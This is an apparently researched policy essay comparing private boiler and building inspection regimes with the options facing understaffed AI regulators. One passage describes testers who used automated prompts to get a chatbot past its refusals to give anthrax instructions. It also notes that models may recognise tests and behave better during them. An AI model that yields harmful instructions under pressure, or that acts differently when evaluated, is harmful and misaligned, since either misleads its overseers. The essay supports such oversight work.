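# Private inspection systems and what they teach AI regulators with few staff

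## How regulators use private inspectors, and why AI regulators are considering it

Safety regulators have to find out whether companies follow the rules, but they often have few staff who can judge the technology. Many rely on private inspectors, who are people or firms outside government whose checks a regulator accepts as evidence that someone met a rule. Insurance company employees examine steam boilers, private surveyors approve building work, and commercial laboratories test toys, radio equipment and voting machines. In this arrangement, which can be called delegated inspection, the regulator keeps its legal authority while private inspectors do the checking, often for a fee from the party they inspect.

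Several governments now face the same staff shortage with artificial intelligence (AI). They want to know whether the most capable general-purpose models could escape human control or help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. Much of the evidence comes from AI evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Few people can run these tests well, and governments must compete to hire them with frontier developers, the companies that train these models. Outside firms and nonprofit groups already evaluate models, and some 2026 laws provide for outside audits, so a small AI regulator might rely on private evaluators much as a city relies on private building surveyors.

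### How many people the AI bodies have

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law (European Parliamentary Research Service, March 2026). On 2 August 2026, the Office gained the power to demand documents, conduct evaluations and request access to models, backed by fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

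The number of staff available to use those powers depends on which units are counted. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that the Office employed more than 140 people. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Stan gave a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The most useful figure is probably the 71 in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, which covers the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, because those two do most of the enforcing.

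The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists about 40 further contract posts in the two units for 2027, if the budget allows. Filling them all would bring the two units to about 111 people. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote as though 38 additional people were about to start, but these may be the same posts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone.

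Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money but no regulatory power. It had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government funding in May, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. The institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, The New York Times reported, but developers do not tell the institute how they train those models.

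The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include testing models for risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons, helping industry draft voluntary standards, and making voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators. It also has a role in the Trump administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

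The centre has a small budget for so many tasks. The New York Times put it at about $10 million for the year, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the operational budget at $15 million and called that too little for the centre's tasks. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year. At the end of September NIST (2026) still listed the centre's frontier assessment and partnerships teams as not hiring.

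New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services with authority to make rules under the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the department will have broad enforcement authority. The law firm Davis Polk, writing before the office had a name, said that large developers must report safety incidents to the department and that the state attorney general can also enforce some of the obligations.

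### Who does what in an inspection

Inspecting a passenger lift can involve many parties. A committee of engineers writes a standard for the brakes and cables, and a legislature makes it binding. An accreditation body then examines an inspection company and formally recognises it as competent and impartial for that kind of work. This accreditation covers the company's general ability to inspect lifts, not the condition of any particular lift. An inspector from the company examines the lift and sends a report to the building's owner and perhaps to the city. The city can fine the owner or shut the lift down.

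Private inspection involves five jobs: writing the standard, accrediting the inspector, inspecting, receiving the report, and punishing violations. A different organisation may do each job, or one may do several. The system can fail at any handover between jobs. For example, if the law requires the report to go only to the owner, the city can punish violations but has no way of knowing about them.

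The AI bodies handle very different parts of this chain. The AI Office handles nearly all of it. Its staff work on codes of practice, design evaluation methods, test models, receive developers' documents, and can order corrections or impose fines, which helps explain why 71 people seem so few. Britain's institute inspects and reports its findings to developers, who then try to fix the problems, but it cannot make them do so. CAISSI works through voluntary agreements. New York's office will mostly make rules and receive incident reports.

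New York's law follows SB 53, a 2025 California statute. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which developers, who hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Under another law, SB 813, the state designates private assessors of AI systems, called independent verification organizations.

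### Testing, inspecting and auditing

Inspectors also differ in what they examine, and a different international standard applies to each type of inspector. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish these standards jointly, under the prefix ISO/IEC.

A testing laboratory takes a sample product, such as a kettle, applies a set method and reports the result. ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory to show that its staff are competent, that its methods are valid and that it knows how uncertain its measurements are. An inspector examines a particular installation on site, such as a boiler or lift, and has to use more judgement because sites differ. ISO/IEC 17020 covers the competence and impartiality of inspection bodies. A management system auditor reads procedures and records and interviews staff to learn whether a company follows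 its own rules. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers firms that certify management systems.

ISO/IEC 17065 applies to firms that certify products, processes and services. The certifier reviews the results of tests or inspections and decides whether to grant a certificate. The person who decides must not have done the evaluation.

AI work has counterparts to all of this. Testing a model on a set of hacking tasks is a product test, and the result holds only for the version tested. Checking the security of one data centre is closer to inspecting a boiler. An AI audit is an outside assessment of whether a developer meets a law, a standard or its own safety commitments. It may include evaluations, but much of it resembles the audit of a management system. A developer with weak commitments and orderly records could therefore pass an audit while selling a dangerous model, because the auditor was checking whether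 it kept those commitments.

### Six questions about any inspection system

Two delegated systems can look alike on an organisation chart and work very differently. Six questions bring out most of the difference.

1. Who chooses the inspector? An inspected party that chooses can drop a strict inspector for a lenient one, and inspectors know it. A regulator can take the choice away by assigning inspectors itself.
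2. Who pays? A fee from the inspected party creates a conflict of interest: a stake, financial or otherwise, that gives an inspector a reason to report something other than what the inspector found. Experiments suggest that such payment can bias reports.
3. What standard applies? An inspector can measure the thickness of a boiler wall and compare it with a number. A phrase like "adequate safeguards" leaves room for argument, and for giving a good client the benefit of the doubt.
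4. Who sees the report? It may go to the client alone, to the regulator, or to the public. Publication lets outsiders catch mistakes, though a detailed account of how testers broke a model's safeguards could also help people who want to misuse it.
5. Who re-inspects? Re-inspection is a second check, by the regulator or its agent, of work that a private inspector has already reported on. A regulator that never does it will learn about bad inspectors mainly from accidents and complaints.
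6. Who bears the loss when a pass is false? A false pass is a report that something complies when it does not. An insurer that inspects a boiler and also insures it will pay for the explosion. A laboratory that wrongly clears a toy may lose little more than a customer, unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

A regulator can make up for light penalties with more re-inspection, or the reverse. Suppose an inspector cares only about money. A false pass keeps a client whose future fees are worth *F*. Someone discovers the false pass with probability *p*, and discovery costs the inspector *L* in fines, damages and lost business. Honesty is more profitable only if *p* × *L* is greater than *F*. If re-inspectors catch one false pass in fifty, *L* must be more than fifty times *F*; if they catch one in five, it must be more than five times *F*. The regulator can also reduce *F* by choosing the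 inspector itself, so that a lenient report wins no repeat business. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because most inspectors have other reasons to be honest, such as professional pride. But it shows why one can tell little about how well a system will work from its rule about fees alone.

### A shortage of hands or a shortage of expertise

Private inspectors are most useful to a regulator that has expertise but too few staff. A city with ten lift engineers and twenty thousand lifts can have private inspectors check the lifts while its own engineers, who know what a good inspection looks like, read the reports and re-inspect a sample. A city with no lift engineers can hire the same inspectors, but nobody on its staff can tell a careful report from a careless one or notice a gap in the standard.

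An accurate report of an AI evaluation can still mislead a regulator. When the British institute's testers asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, it refused, The New York Times reported. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. A tester who had stopped after the refusals could have truthfully written that the model declined every request. A regulator would need to understand testing to ask how hard the tester had tried. It would also have to ask whether the model had recognised the test and behaved better as a result, a problem the institute's researchers are studying.

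Delegation can make a shortage of expertise worse. People learn to judge evaluations largely by running them, so a regulator that outsources all of this work gives its staff no practice. Private evaluators also recruit from the same small pool, and public bodies already struggle to hire from it. The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Transformer found in 2025 that the AI Office had lost at least two people to the British institute. The AI Office's new contract posts run for one year at first and six years at most.

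On the other hand, a private evaluator that works for several governments can employ specialists whom no single state could afford. A regulator can also consult outside experts without hiring them, though they help most when someone on its staff knows what to ask. The AI Office, for example, can turn to a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes as support for enforcement.

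The AI bodies lack different things. The AI Office, whose safety unit is made up mostly of technical people, seems mainly to need more staff. The British institute has the skills but lacks the authority. New York seems to have the hardest task, because its office will open inside a department that is experienced in supervising banks and insurers. That experience should help the office read audits and pursue companies that file late or file meaningless reports. To judge evaluations of frontier models, it will also need at least a few people who have run them.

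## Boiler inspection by insurance companies in the United States

Many boiler inspectors in the United States work for the companies that insure the boilers, so their employer pays if one explodes. Few private inspectors have such a direct reason to look for faults, which makes boilers a good case for studying how much delegated inspection can achieve when the incentives are favourable.

Auditors in Texas found that private inspectors were about as punctual as the state's own. Audits in several states found that the states did less well at the work they had kept for themselves. They lost track of boilers, left repairs unchecked and did little to test the quality of private inspections. Similar weaknesses contributed to a 2017 explosion in St. Louis that killed four people.

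### How insurers came to inspect boilers

Steam boilers powered American factories and ships in the nineteenth century, and they often exploded. A group of engineers and businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, believed that regular inspection could prevent most of the explosions, and in 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors examined the boiler and told the owner what to repair, and the company paid if the boiler exploded anyway. The firm is still in the business, and North Carolina uses it to inspect the boilers in the state's own insurance programme.

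Inspectors also needed an agreed standard. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Two years later the state adopted rules for boiler construction. Other states and cities wrote different rules, so a boiler that was legal in one place could be illegal in the next. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a common code that governments could adopt into law. The code now also covers pressure vessels, which are closed tanks that hold gas or liquid under pressure.

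The chief boiler inspectors of several states and cities formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors in 1919 to make practice more uniform. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022), the National Board trains inspectors and grants them commissions, which are personal credentials for a specific kind of work. It also accredits repair companies and keeps records of vessels built to the ASME code, about 34.9 million of them by March 2022. Since 1946 it has published the National Board Inspection Code, which covers installation, repair and the inspection of equipment already in use.

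The National Board saves a small regulator a good deal of work. A state that accepts the Board's commissions does not have to write its own test of whether inspectors understand corrosion or welding. It can also adopt an inspection code that specialists revise every two years. The state still has to find out which boilers are in use and whether anyone has inspected them.

### How a boiler gets its certificate

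A new high-pressure boiler in a Virginia laundry illustrates the process. The Virginia Office of the State Inspector General's *Virginia Occupational Safety and Health & Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Programs* (2024) describes most of the steps. The law forbids the laundry to operate the boiler until a state or private inspector has inspected and certified it. The laundry has to report the boiler to the state, because the Department of Labor and Industry usually learns of new equipment only from owners. The boiler then goes on the register, the regulator's list of everything that must be inspected.

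A company that insures a boiler can send one of its own inspectors to examine it. In Maine, the inspector's authority comes from a state licence, according to the law on *Authorized inspectors* published by the Maine Legislature. The insurer's employee applies for the licence, and must hold a current National Board commission and meet the state's own requirements. The state does not pay the inspector, and the licence lasts only while the inspector works for a boiler insurer. In Illinois, the insurer asks the state to commission its inspectors, according to FindLaw's *Special Inspectors*.

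Some insurers hire an authorized inspection agency, which is an insurer or inspection company accredited to inspect boilers and pressure vessels for North American jurisdictions. The Florida Senate's *Boiler inspections by insurance companies and local governmental agencies* (2018) requires a company that insures a boiler in a place of public assembly to inspect it or contract with such an agency. The insurer must also tell the state each year which agencies it used and monitor whether the inspections happen.

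The inspector examines the inside of the laundry's boiler once a year and, where possible, the outside while the boiler is running. If the inspector finds no defects, or the owner corrects any that are found, the boiler receives a certificate. Virginia's labour commissioner can authorise private inspectors to issue certificates themselves. The inspector must send a report to the state within 30 days, and an owner who runs a boiler without a valid certificate risks a civil penalty of up to $100 a day.

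States differ in how they divide the work and the cost. In Texas, private inspectors check insured boilers and state staff check uninsured ones. According to The Habitat Group's *DOB Clarifies Boiler Inspection Rules*, only an authorized insurance company may inspect a high-pressure boiler in New York City, and it must do so twice a year. Maine exempts owners of insured boilers from state inspection fees. In August 2025, North Carolina began billing inspection agencies for operating certificates, and it requires them to recover the money from boiler owners.

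### Why an insurer would inspect carefully, and when it might not

Most private inspectors suffer for a false pass only if someone discovers it. An insurer that passes a dangerous boiler has to pay if the boiler explodes, even if nobody examines the inspection report. In a hypothetical case where a visit costs $500 and an explosion would cost the insurer $2 million, the visit saves the insurer money on average if it lowers the chance of an explosion during the policy by more than one in 4,000. An insurer might therefore inspect a large boiler even if no law required it.

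FM Global, a commercial property insurer, told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board in 2017 that it had inspected pressure vessels in all fifty states in the previous five years. It had 186 inspectors with National Board credentials. It also listed twelve states that it said had no pressure vessel code, so at least some of these inspections were probably voluntary.

An insurer also has tools that an ordinary inspector lacks. It can charge more to cover a badly kept boiler or refuse to cover it. Claims from many customers should also help it learn which faults lead to accidents.

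Insurers have less incentive to inspect when the possible loss is small. If the policy on a small heating boiler would pay out at most $50,000, the same $500 visit saves the insurer money only if it lowers the chance of an explosion by more than one in a hundred. Few boilers are dangerous enough for that. An insurer concerned only with claims would skip the visit or keep it short, which is a good reason for a law like Florida's that requires the insurer to inspect.

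Harm to outsiders is a more serious gap. An insurer pays only for what its policy covers, and equipment insurance typically covers the owner's own machinery and buildings. Injured neighbours may have to claim under a separate liability policy, perhaps from another company, and every policy has a limit. The insurer that sends the inspector may therefore bear only a small part of the total damage. Insurance for AI risks would have the same problem.

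Competition for customers can also weaken an insurer's incentive to inspect strictly. An owner who loses money by shutting down a factory for repairs may look for a more lenient insurer the next year. Corrosion often takes much longer than a year to destroy a tank, so an insurer that overlooks it may no longer cover the tank when it fails. The owner also needs the certificate to operate and may prefer an inspector who issues it quickly. An insurer with many customers and long experience has good reason to resist this pressure, but its salespeople may be more willing to give in to keep a customer.

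### State and private inspectors in Texas

The best direct comparison, now more than a decade old, is the Texas State Auditor's Office report *Selected Inspection Activities at the Department of Licensing and Regulation* (2013). It examined a programme in which private inspectors did about two-thirds of the work. The auditors measured punctuality and paperwork but did not compare how often insured and uninsured boilers exploded. The first row below gives figures for fiscal year 2012. The other rows cover September 2010 to February 2013 and include only boilers that were still active at the end of that period.

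| | State inspectors | Private inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| All inspections, fiscal 2012 | 9,362 | 17,991 |
| Repeat inspections | 14,983 | 38,221 |
| Repeat inspections done late | 53.0% | 51.9% |
| More than 30 days late | 28.4% | 29.3% |
| More than a year late | 5.5% | 4.3% |
| Inspections that found violations | 2,054 | 2,385 |
| Of these, repairs not verified on time | 58.9% | 64.4% |

Private and state inspectors both did more than half of their repeat inspections late, though many were late by less than a month. Private inspectors were slightly less likely to be more than a year late and somewhat more likely to miss the deadline for checking a repair, but neither difference was large. Using private inspectors evidently did not make inspections in Texas less punctual, and it saved the state's own staff about 18,000 visits a year.

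The violation counts are harder to interpret. The auditors counted 61,239 inspections. Subtracting both groups' repeat inspections leaves 8,035, presumably first inspections of new boilers, and the audit does not say how many of these each group did. If state inspectors did them all, they found violations in 8.9% of their inspections (2,054 of 23,018), against 6.2% for private inspectors (2,385 of 38,221). If private inspectors did them all, the rates were 13.7% for state inspectors (2,054 of 14,983) and 5.2% for private inspectors (2,385 of 46,256). The true rates must lie between these limits, so state inspectors reported violations more often however the first inspections were divided.

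Some private inspectors may have gone easy on their customers, but private and state inspectors also saw different boilers. State inspectors saw the uninsured ones, whose owners may have spent less on maintenance or failed to find an insurer willing to cover them. Insurers may also have persuaded their customers to fix faults before the official visit. And because Texas left inspectors to judge for themselves when a boiler was unsafe, the two groups may have recorded the same fault differently.

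State engineers could have settled much of this by re-inspecting a random sample of the boilers that private inspectors had recently passed and counting the faults those inspectors had missed. The department told the auditors that it did not routinely do this for anyone's inspections. It relied on the inspectors' credentials, although a qualified inspector can still do a poor inspection. The auditors tested 121 reports and found that every inspector was in good standing.

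The auditors also found a problem with the register. Inspectors were supposed to stick a numbered decal from the department on each new boiler and put the number in their first report. The department could not account for 13,601 (15.5%) of the 87,675 decals it had issued since 1991. Many of those may have been lost or never used, but the auditors investigated eight of the missing numbers and found that seven were probably on working boilers. They chose the eight by judgement, not at random, so one cannot apply that share to the rest.

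Still, even a few thousand missing boilers would be serious, because the department could not notice a late inspection of a boiler it had no record of. The punctuality figures in the table cover only recorded boilers. Private inspectors may have examined all the missing boilers properly the first time, but after that the state depended on the owner or the insurer to remember the next inspection.

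The department agreed with the auditors and promised a new reporting system that would send every first inspection report to senior staff for approval. It also expected the system to keep better track of decals. Senior staff can catch a missing number or an implausible pressure by reading a report, but finding a crack that the inspector missed would require someone to examine the boiler again.

### Backlogs in other states

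More recent audits suggest that these problems persist and extend beyond Texas. The Illinois Auditor General's *State Compliance Examination* (2026) covers the two years to June 2024 and compares state inspectors with "special inspectors", whom Illinois commissions at the request of insurers and certain other companies. The auditors sampled 39 power boilers, which operate at high pressure and need both an internal and an external inspection every year. State inspectors had missed 5 of their 30 inspections. The auditors could not tell whether special inspectors had carried out 38 of their 120.

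Most of those 38 were external inspections, because the law requires a special inspector to report an external inspection only if it reveals danger or a violation. This rule presumably saves paperwork, but when the state receives no report, it cannot tell whether the boiler passed or the inspector never came.

Private ("special") inspectors appeared to do better than state inspectors on low-pressure boilers, which must be inspected every two years. State inspectors missed 7 of 28 inspections and did another 6 between 83 and 887 days late. Special inspectors were late for 3 of 31, by at most 94 days. In another sample, however, a special inspection of one pressure vessel was 1,420 days late.

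These findings do not support a firm ranking of the two groups, because the samples were small and the auditors warned that the state's lists were too unreliable to show whether the samples were representative. The lists included inactive boilers and left out some that were due for inspection. The Illinois Legislative Audit Commission's *Review of Office of the State Fire Marshal* reports that 15 of 56 supposed power boilers in the previous examination were historical machines kept for exhibitions, such as steam traction engines.

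The fire marshal's office, which runs the programme, blamed its database, employee error and an inspector's post that had been vacant for a year. It also pointed out that owners are responsible for scheduling inspections. But according to the Illinois Auditor General's *Office of the State Fire Marshal Compliance Examination* (2026), the office told auditors that when it tried to collect inspection fees, it was often hard to determine who was responsible for a boiler. Auditors have raised the inspection problem in every examination since 2020, and the Illinois Auditor General's *Report Digest* from 2004 noted many overdue boilers.

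Virginia's staff shortage was more severe. The Virginia Office of the State Inspector General found in 2024 that between 40% and 50% of the positions in the state's boiler programme were vacant. The state was still developing a programme to check the quality of inspections by insurers and contractors, but the people who were supposed to develop it had more urgent work.

Inspectors also often reported violations to Virginia late. The auditors sampled 30 violations and found that inspectors had reported 22 of them after the 30-day limit, including one filed more than two years after the inspection. Only 3 of 25 sampled certificates involved a late report. The samples are small, and the audit does not explain the difference. Inspectors may have waited for owners to make repairs before filing. That would spare owners some embarrassment, but the state would not know about a faulty boiler while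 it was most dangerous.

Virginia did not fine any of the owners in those 30 cases for running a boiler without a valid certificate. The department replied that the owner was the one breaking the law and that it could not constantly monitor every boiler. Both points are fair, but an owner who expects no penalty has little reason to get a valid certificate promptly. The department also failed to ensure that 15 sampled boilers and pressure vessels were inspected before use.

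In Michigan the weakest point was the follow-up visit, when an inspector returns to see whether the owner has corrected a violation. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Selected Activities Within the Bureau of Construction Codes* (2021) found that 12.7% of routine boiler inspections and 96.1% of follow-ups were overdue in May 2020. Inspectors generally scheduled follow-ups to take place within 30 days, yet about half of the overdue ones were more than a year late. Only 2 of the state's 15 boiler inspector posts were vacant, and the auditors also blamed uneven supervision by managers, so more staff alone might not have cleared the backlog.

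A state that delegates boiler inspections avoids many site visits, but it still has to keep the register, notice when a report fails to arrive, check that owners make repairs and punish those who do not. A few clerks and a good database can do much of this work, at far less cost than inspecting every boiler. If the state doesn't do it, nobody outside the government has much reason to, and these audits found the states falling short on these tasks.

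### The explosion at the Loy-Lange Box Company

The Loy-Lange Box Company made cardboard in St. Louis and used steam to heat the paper. In 1997 it added a steel tank about 17 feet tall that collected hot water and fed it to the steam generators. The water was usually about 330°F, far above its normal boiling point, and only the pressure in the tank kept it liquid. If such a tank breaks open, the water flashes into steam and the tank explodes.

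Oxygen in the water slowly corroded the bottom of the tank. Over the next twenty years the city, the insurer, the company and a repair inspector each had a chance to catch the problem. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents but cannot punish anyone, worked out why none of them did.

The National Board's records included the tank and certified that its manufacturer had built it to the ASME code. St. Louis had its own boiler ordinance, which exempted the city from Missouri's rules and required an installation permit. Neither Loy-Lange nor its contractors ever applied for one, so the tank was not on the city's register and the city did not know that it existed.

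City inspectors could still have found the unregistered tank, because it stood right beside one of Loy-Lange's steam generators, which were on the register. The ordinance required them to inspect every boiler and pressure vessel once a year, but they inspected the steam generators only four times during the tank's twenty years of service, in 1998, 1999, 2007 and 2010. The city's installation records still described generators from the 1960s that Loy-Lange had replaced by 2001.

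The city's inspection office had too few people for its duties, which also included heating systems, car lifts and carnival rides. It deliberately gave boilers low priority because badly installed home furnaces had killed residents with carbon monoxide, while the law already required a licensed operator at many commercial boilers. One employee called a boiler inspection a "double review" and said he would "love to have 30 mechanical inspectors". This was a reasonable way to ration staff, but an operator's licence covered running the equipment and did not qualify anyone to inspect it.

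Loy-Lange's insurer was FM Global, which had inspected vessels in all fifty states but carried out no boiler and machinery inspections at the factory. It told investigators that it did not perform legally required inspections in St. Louis because of the city's code, but they found that nothing in the code prevented an insurer from inspecting. FM Global may have decided that a voluntary visit to one small factory was not worth the expense, but the investigation does not establish that. Having money at stake did not lead the insurer to inspect this tank.

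In 2004 Clayton, which had designed the steam system, recommended at least three times that Loy-Lange have the tank inspected for corrosion. The investigators found no sign that Loy-Lange did so.

### Who accepted the 2012 repair

In November 2012 the bottom of the tank began to leak. Loy-Lange hired Kickham Boiler and Engineering, which held a National Board certificate for such repairs. Kickham cut a circle out of the corroded bottom and welded in a new steel patch, leaving a ring of the original metal around it. The design required steel at least 0.2204 inches thick. Laboratory examination after the explosion suggested that part of the ring had been about 0.101 inches thick when Kickham welded the patch to it.

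Kickham's workers had judged the thickness of the steel by eye, by touch and with a tape measure. They told investigators that the old and new steel both measured a quarter of an inch. Calipers or an ultrasonic gauge would probably have shown that this was wrong.

National Board rules required an independent inspector to take part in the repair, and Kickham used one from Arise, an authorized inspection agency. The inspector did not examine the damaged tank beforehand, require the work to stop at any point for a check, or watch the repair. The inspector attended the final pressure test, which the tank passed, and signed the form that accepted the repair as permanent and compliant with the code. The test showed that the tank did not leak at 110 pounds per square inch that day, but it could not measure how thick the steel was or predict how long it would last.

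The rules allowed nearly all of this. They listed the inspector's duties but let the inspector decide how closely to follow a particular job. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticised that discretion and concluded that the accident might not have happened if the inspector had found and rejected the bad repair.

Arise also had less incentive to be strict than an insurer would have had. It did not insure Loy-Lange and apparently would not have to pay if the tank exploded. Kickham was in effect its customer, because a repair company must keep a contract with an authorized inspection agency to hold its National Board certificate. The agency's staff also take part in the audit that the repair company must pass to get or renew the certificate. Nothing in the investigation shows that Arise was lenient to keep a client, but this case lacked the inspection system's main advantage, which is that the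 inspector's employer pays for the damage.

A month after the repair, Kickham proposed replacing the whole bottom of the tank and the lowest four feet of its wall with thicker steel. Loy-Lange kept using the patched tank, and the old ring continued to corrode.

On Friday, 31 March 2017, operators noticed another leak. They called a welding company, which could not come until Monday, and ran the tank for the rest of the day. They started it again on Monday morning, and at about 7:20 the old ring tore all the way round. The explosion killed one Loy-Lange worker and threw the tank, which weighed about a ton, into the air. It came down about 520 feet away through the roof of a laundry business and killed three people there.

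Three of the four people killed had no connection with Loy-Lange, so a policy that covered only its factory would not have counted their deaths as a loss. The torn steel was 0.012 inches thick in one place. The investigators blamed the accident mainly on Loy-Lange's poor safety practices and Kickham's repair, and said that the city, Arise and the National Board's loose rules contributed. They concluded that a proper inspection by anyone, followed by suitable action, could have prevented the accident.

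### What St. Louis changed

The city first responded by delegating more of the inspection work. A 2018 ordinance required an approved independent agency to inspect every boiler and pressure vessel each year and file a report with the city. It set no standard for the inspections. It clearly required National Board credentials only for private inspectors of certain boilers, and a tank like Loy-Lange's was not a boiler. City inspectors did not need the credentials.

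The inspections also did not happen every year. In April 2022 the city had 794 boilers and pressure vessels on its register and had recorded 590 inspections since July 2018, about a fifth of the nearly 3,000 that annual visits would have produced. The pandemic accounts for some of the shortfall, and the register may have contained duplicates. But when the city's own inspectors resumed work, they went only where an owner asked, because the office was still short of staff.

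The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the National Board to tighten its rules for repair inspectors, who could still approve a repair plan without seeing the vessel. It also asked the city to adopt a national inspection standard and to require qualified inspectors for pressure vessels. The city took more than three years to act on those two requests. Its Board of Aldermen voted 14 to 0 on 10 October 2025 to pass a new ordinance, which took effect on 15 November.

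Annual inspections of boilers, steam generators and pressure vessels must now follow Part 2 of the National Board Inspection Code, according to a U.S. Chemical Safety Board *Recommendation Status Change Summary*. The agency's companion *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2026) adds that inspectors must hold current National Board commissions for in-service equipment. The Chemical Safety Board accepted both changes in January 2026 and closed its recommendations.

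Under the new rules, a competent inspector who reached a tank like Loy-Lange's would be much more likely to recognise the danger, but would still have to know the tank was there. The investigators found that the city never inspected Loy-Lange's tank mainly because the company never registered it, and neither of the two recommendations dealt with finding unregistered equipment.

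## Private building inspectors in England, Australia and the United States

A private building inspector usually has less to lose from a mistake than an insurer that inspects a boiler. The developer chooses the inspector and pays the fee, and a fault behind a wall may stay hidden until long after the developer has sold the building. England, Australia and parts of the United States have let developers hire private inspectors, often to save time.

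Building inspectors check plans and construction work against building regulations. Official reviewers in England and Australia concluded that inspectors have a reason to be lenient because they compete for clients. England no longer lets developers choose their inspector for tall residential buildings, and an independent panel wants to end that choice for all other buildings. But the reviewers relied mostly on testimony and documents. None of these governments appears to have measured how often private inspectors approve plans or work that break the regulations, or whether public inspectors do so less often.

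### How England opened building control to competition

English councils once did nearly all building control. The Building Act 1984 let private firms compete with them, according to the Building Control Independent Panel (2026), an expert group appointed by the government to review the system. Ministers wanted more efficiency and more choice for developers. Councils kept the job of enforcing the rules.

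A developer who wants to build forty houses can ask the council to check the work or hire a private firm, legally called a registered building control approver (formerly an approved inspector). The council receives an "initial notice" that the firm has taken the job. The firm then reviews the plans, visits the site as often as it thinks necessary, and issues a final certificate once it has taken reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the work complies.

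The firm cannot order the developer to fix anything. Only the council can issue a compliance notice or a stop notice, or prosecute. A firm that wants formal action has to hand the job back to the council, which is called reversion, and so gives up the client. The panel heard that some firms delay reversion to protect commercial relationships, which can be valuable when a housebuilder has new sites every year.

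In 1986 the government authorised a single private competitor to council inspectors, the National House Building Council (NHBC), which also sells warranties on new homes. The industry objected to NHBC's monopoly on private inspection, and a register for other private inspectors opened in 1997. About 80 private firms now compete with between 250 and 300 council authorities.

In 2012 and 2013 the government dropped several rules requiring developers to notify the council at key stages of construction. Inspectors gained more freedom to decide when to visit, and developers could look for a firm that visited less. The panel heard of houses and extensions that inspectors saw only at completion, when the foundations and drains were already out of sight, so structural defects went unnoticed.

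Fees make the problem worse. Regulations from 2010 limit what councils can recover from developers, while private firms can charge any price to win a job, even one too low to pay for proper inspection. The panel found some evidence that firms took on underpriced work, inspected it too little and later left councils to deal with it. Some firms, such as those in the Assent Group, have closed. A council that inherits a half-finished building cannot easily inspect what the builder has covered up.

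### What the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A public inquiry led by the retired judge Martin Moore-Bick published its final report in September 2024.

Employees of the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, which also owned Grenfell Tower, checked the refurbishment that added the cladding. The inquiry found that the council's building control department had failed to ensure that the design complied with the regulations and bore considerable responsibility for the building's dangerous condition. The surveyor in charge was overworked and inadequately trained. Grenfell was therefore a failure of public inspection, and it is a warning against assuming that public employees will do better than private inspectors.

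The inquiry nevertheless criticised commercial interests in building control generally. It said approved inspectors "had a commercial incentive to acquire and retain clients", which conflicted with their duty to the public. It thought competition created a similar conflict for councils, which lose fee income when a developer goes elsewhere. Many clients, contractors and architects had come to regard building control mainly as a source of advice.

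If the inquiry was right about councils, a government cannot judge private inspectors simply by comparing them with the public inspectors they compete with, because both groups might report few violations to keep their clients. A fairer comparison would use inspectors who did not have to attract clients, but England has had few of those since 1984.

The evidence of commercial pressure was more direct at the organisations that tested and certified building products. Building inspectors cannot test how a wall burns, so they have to rely on laboratory reports or product certificates. In 2014 Celotex, which made most of the insulation later used on Grenfell Tower, tested a wall system at the Building Research Establishment, a formerly government-owned private laboratory. Fire-resistant boards in critical places helped the wall pass, but the test report did not mention them, and the Grenfell inquiry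 found that the laboratory was complicit.

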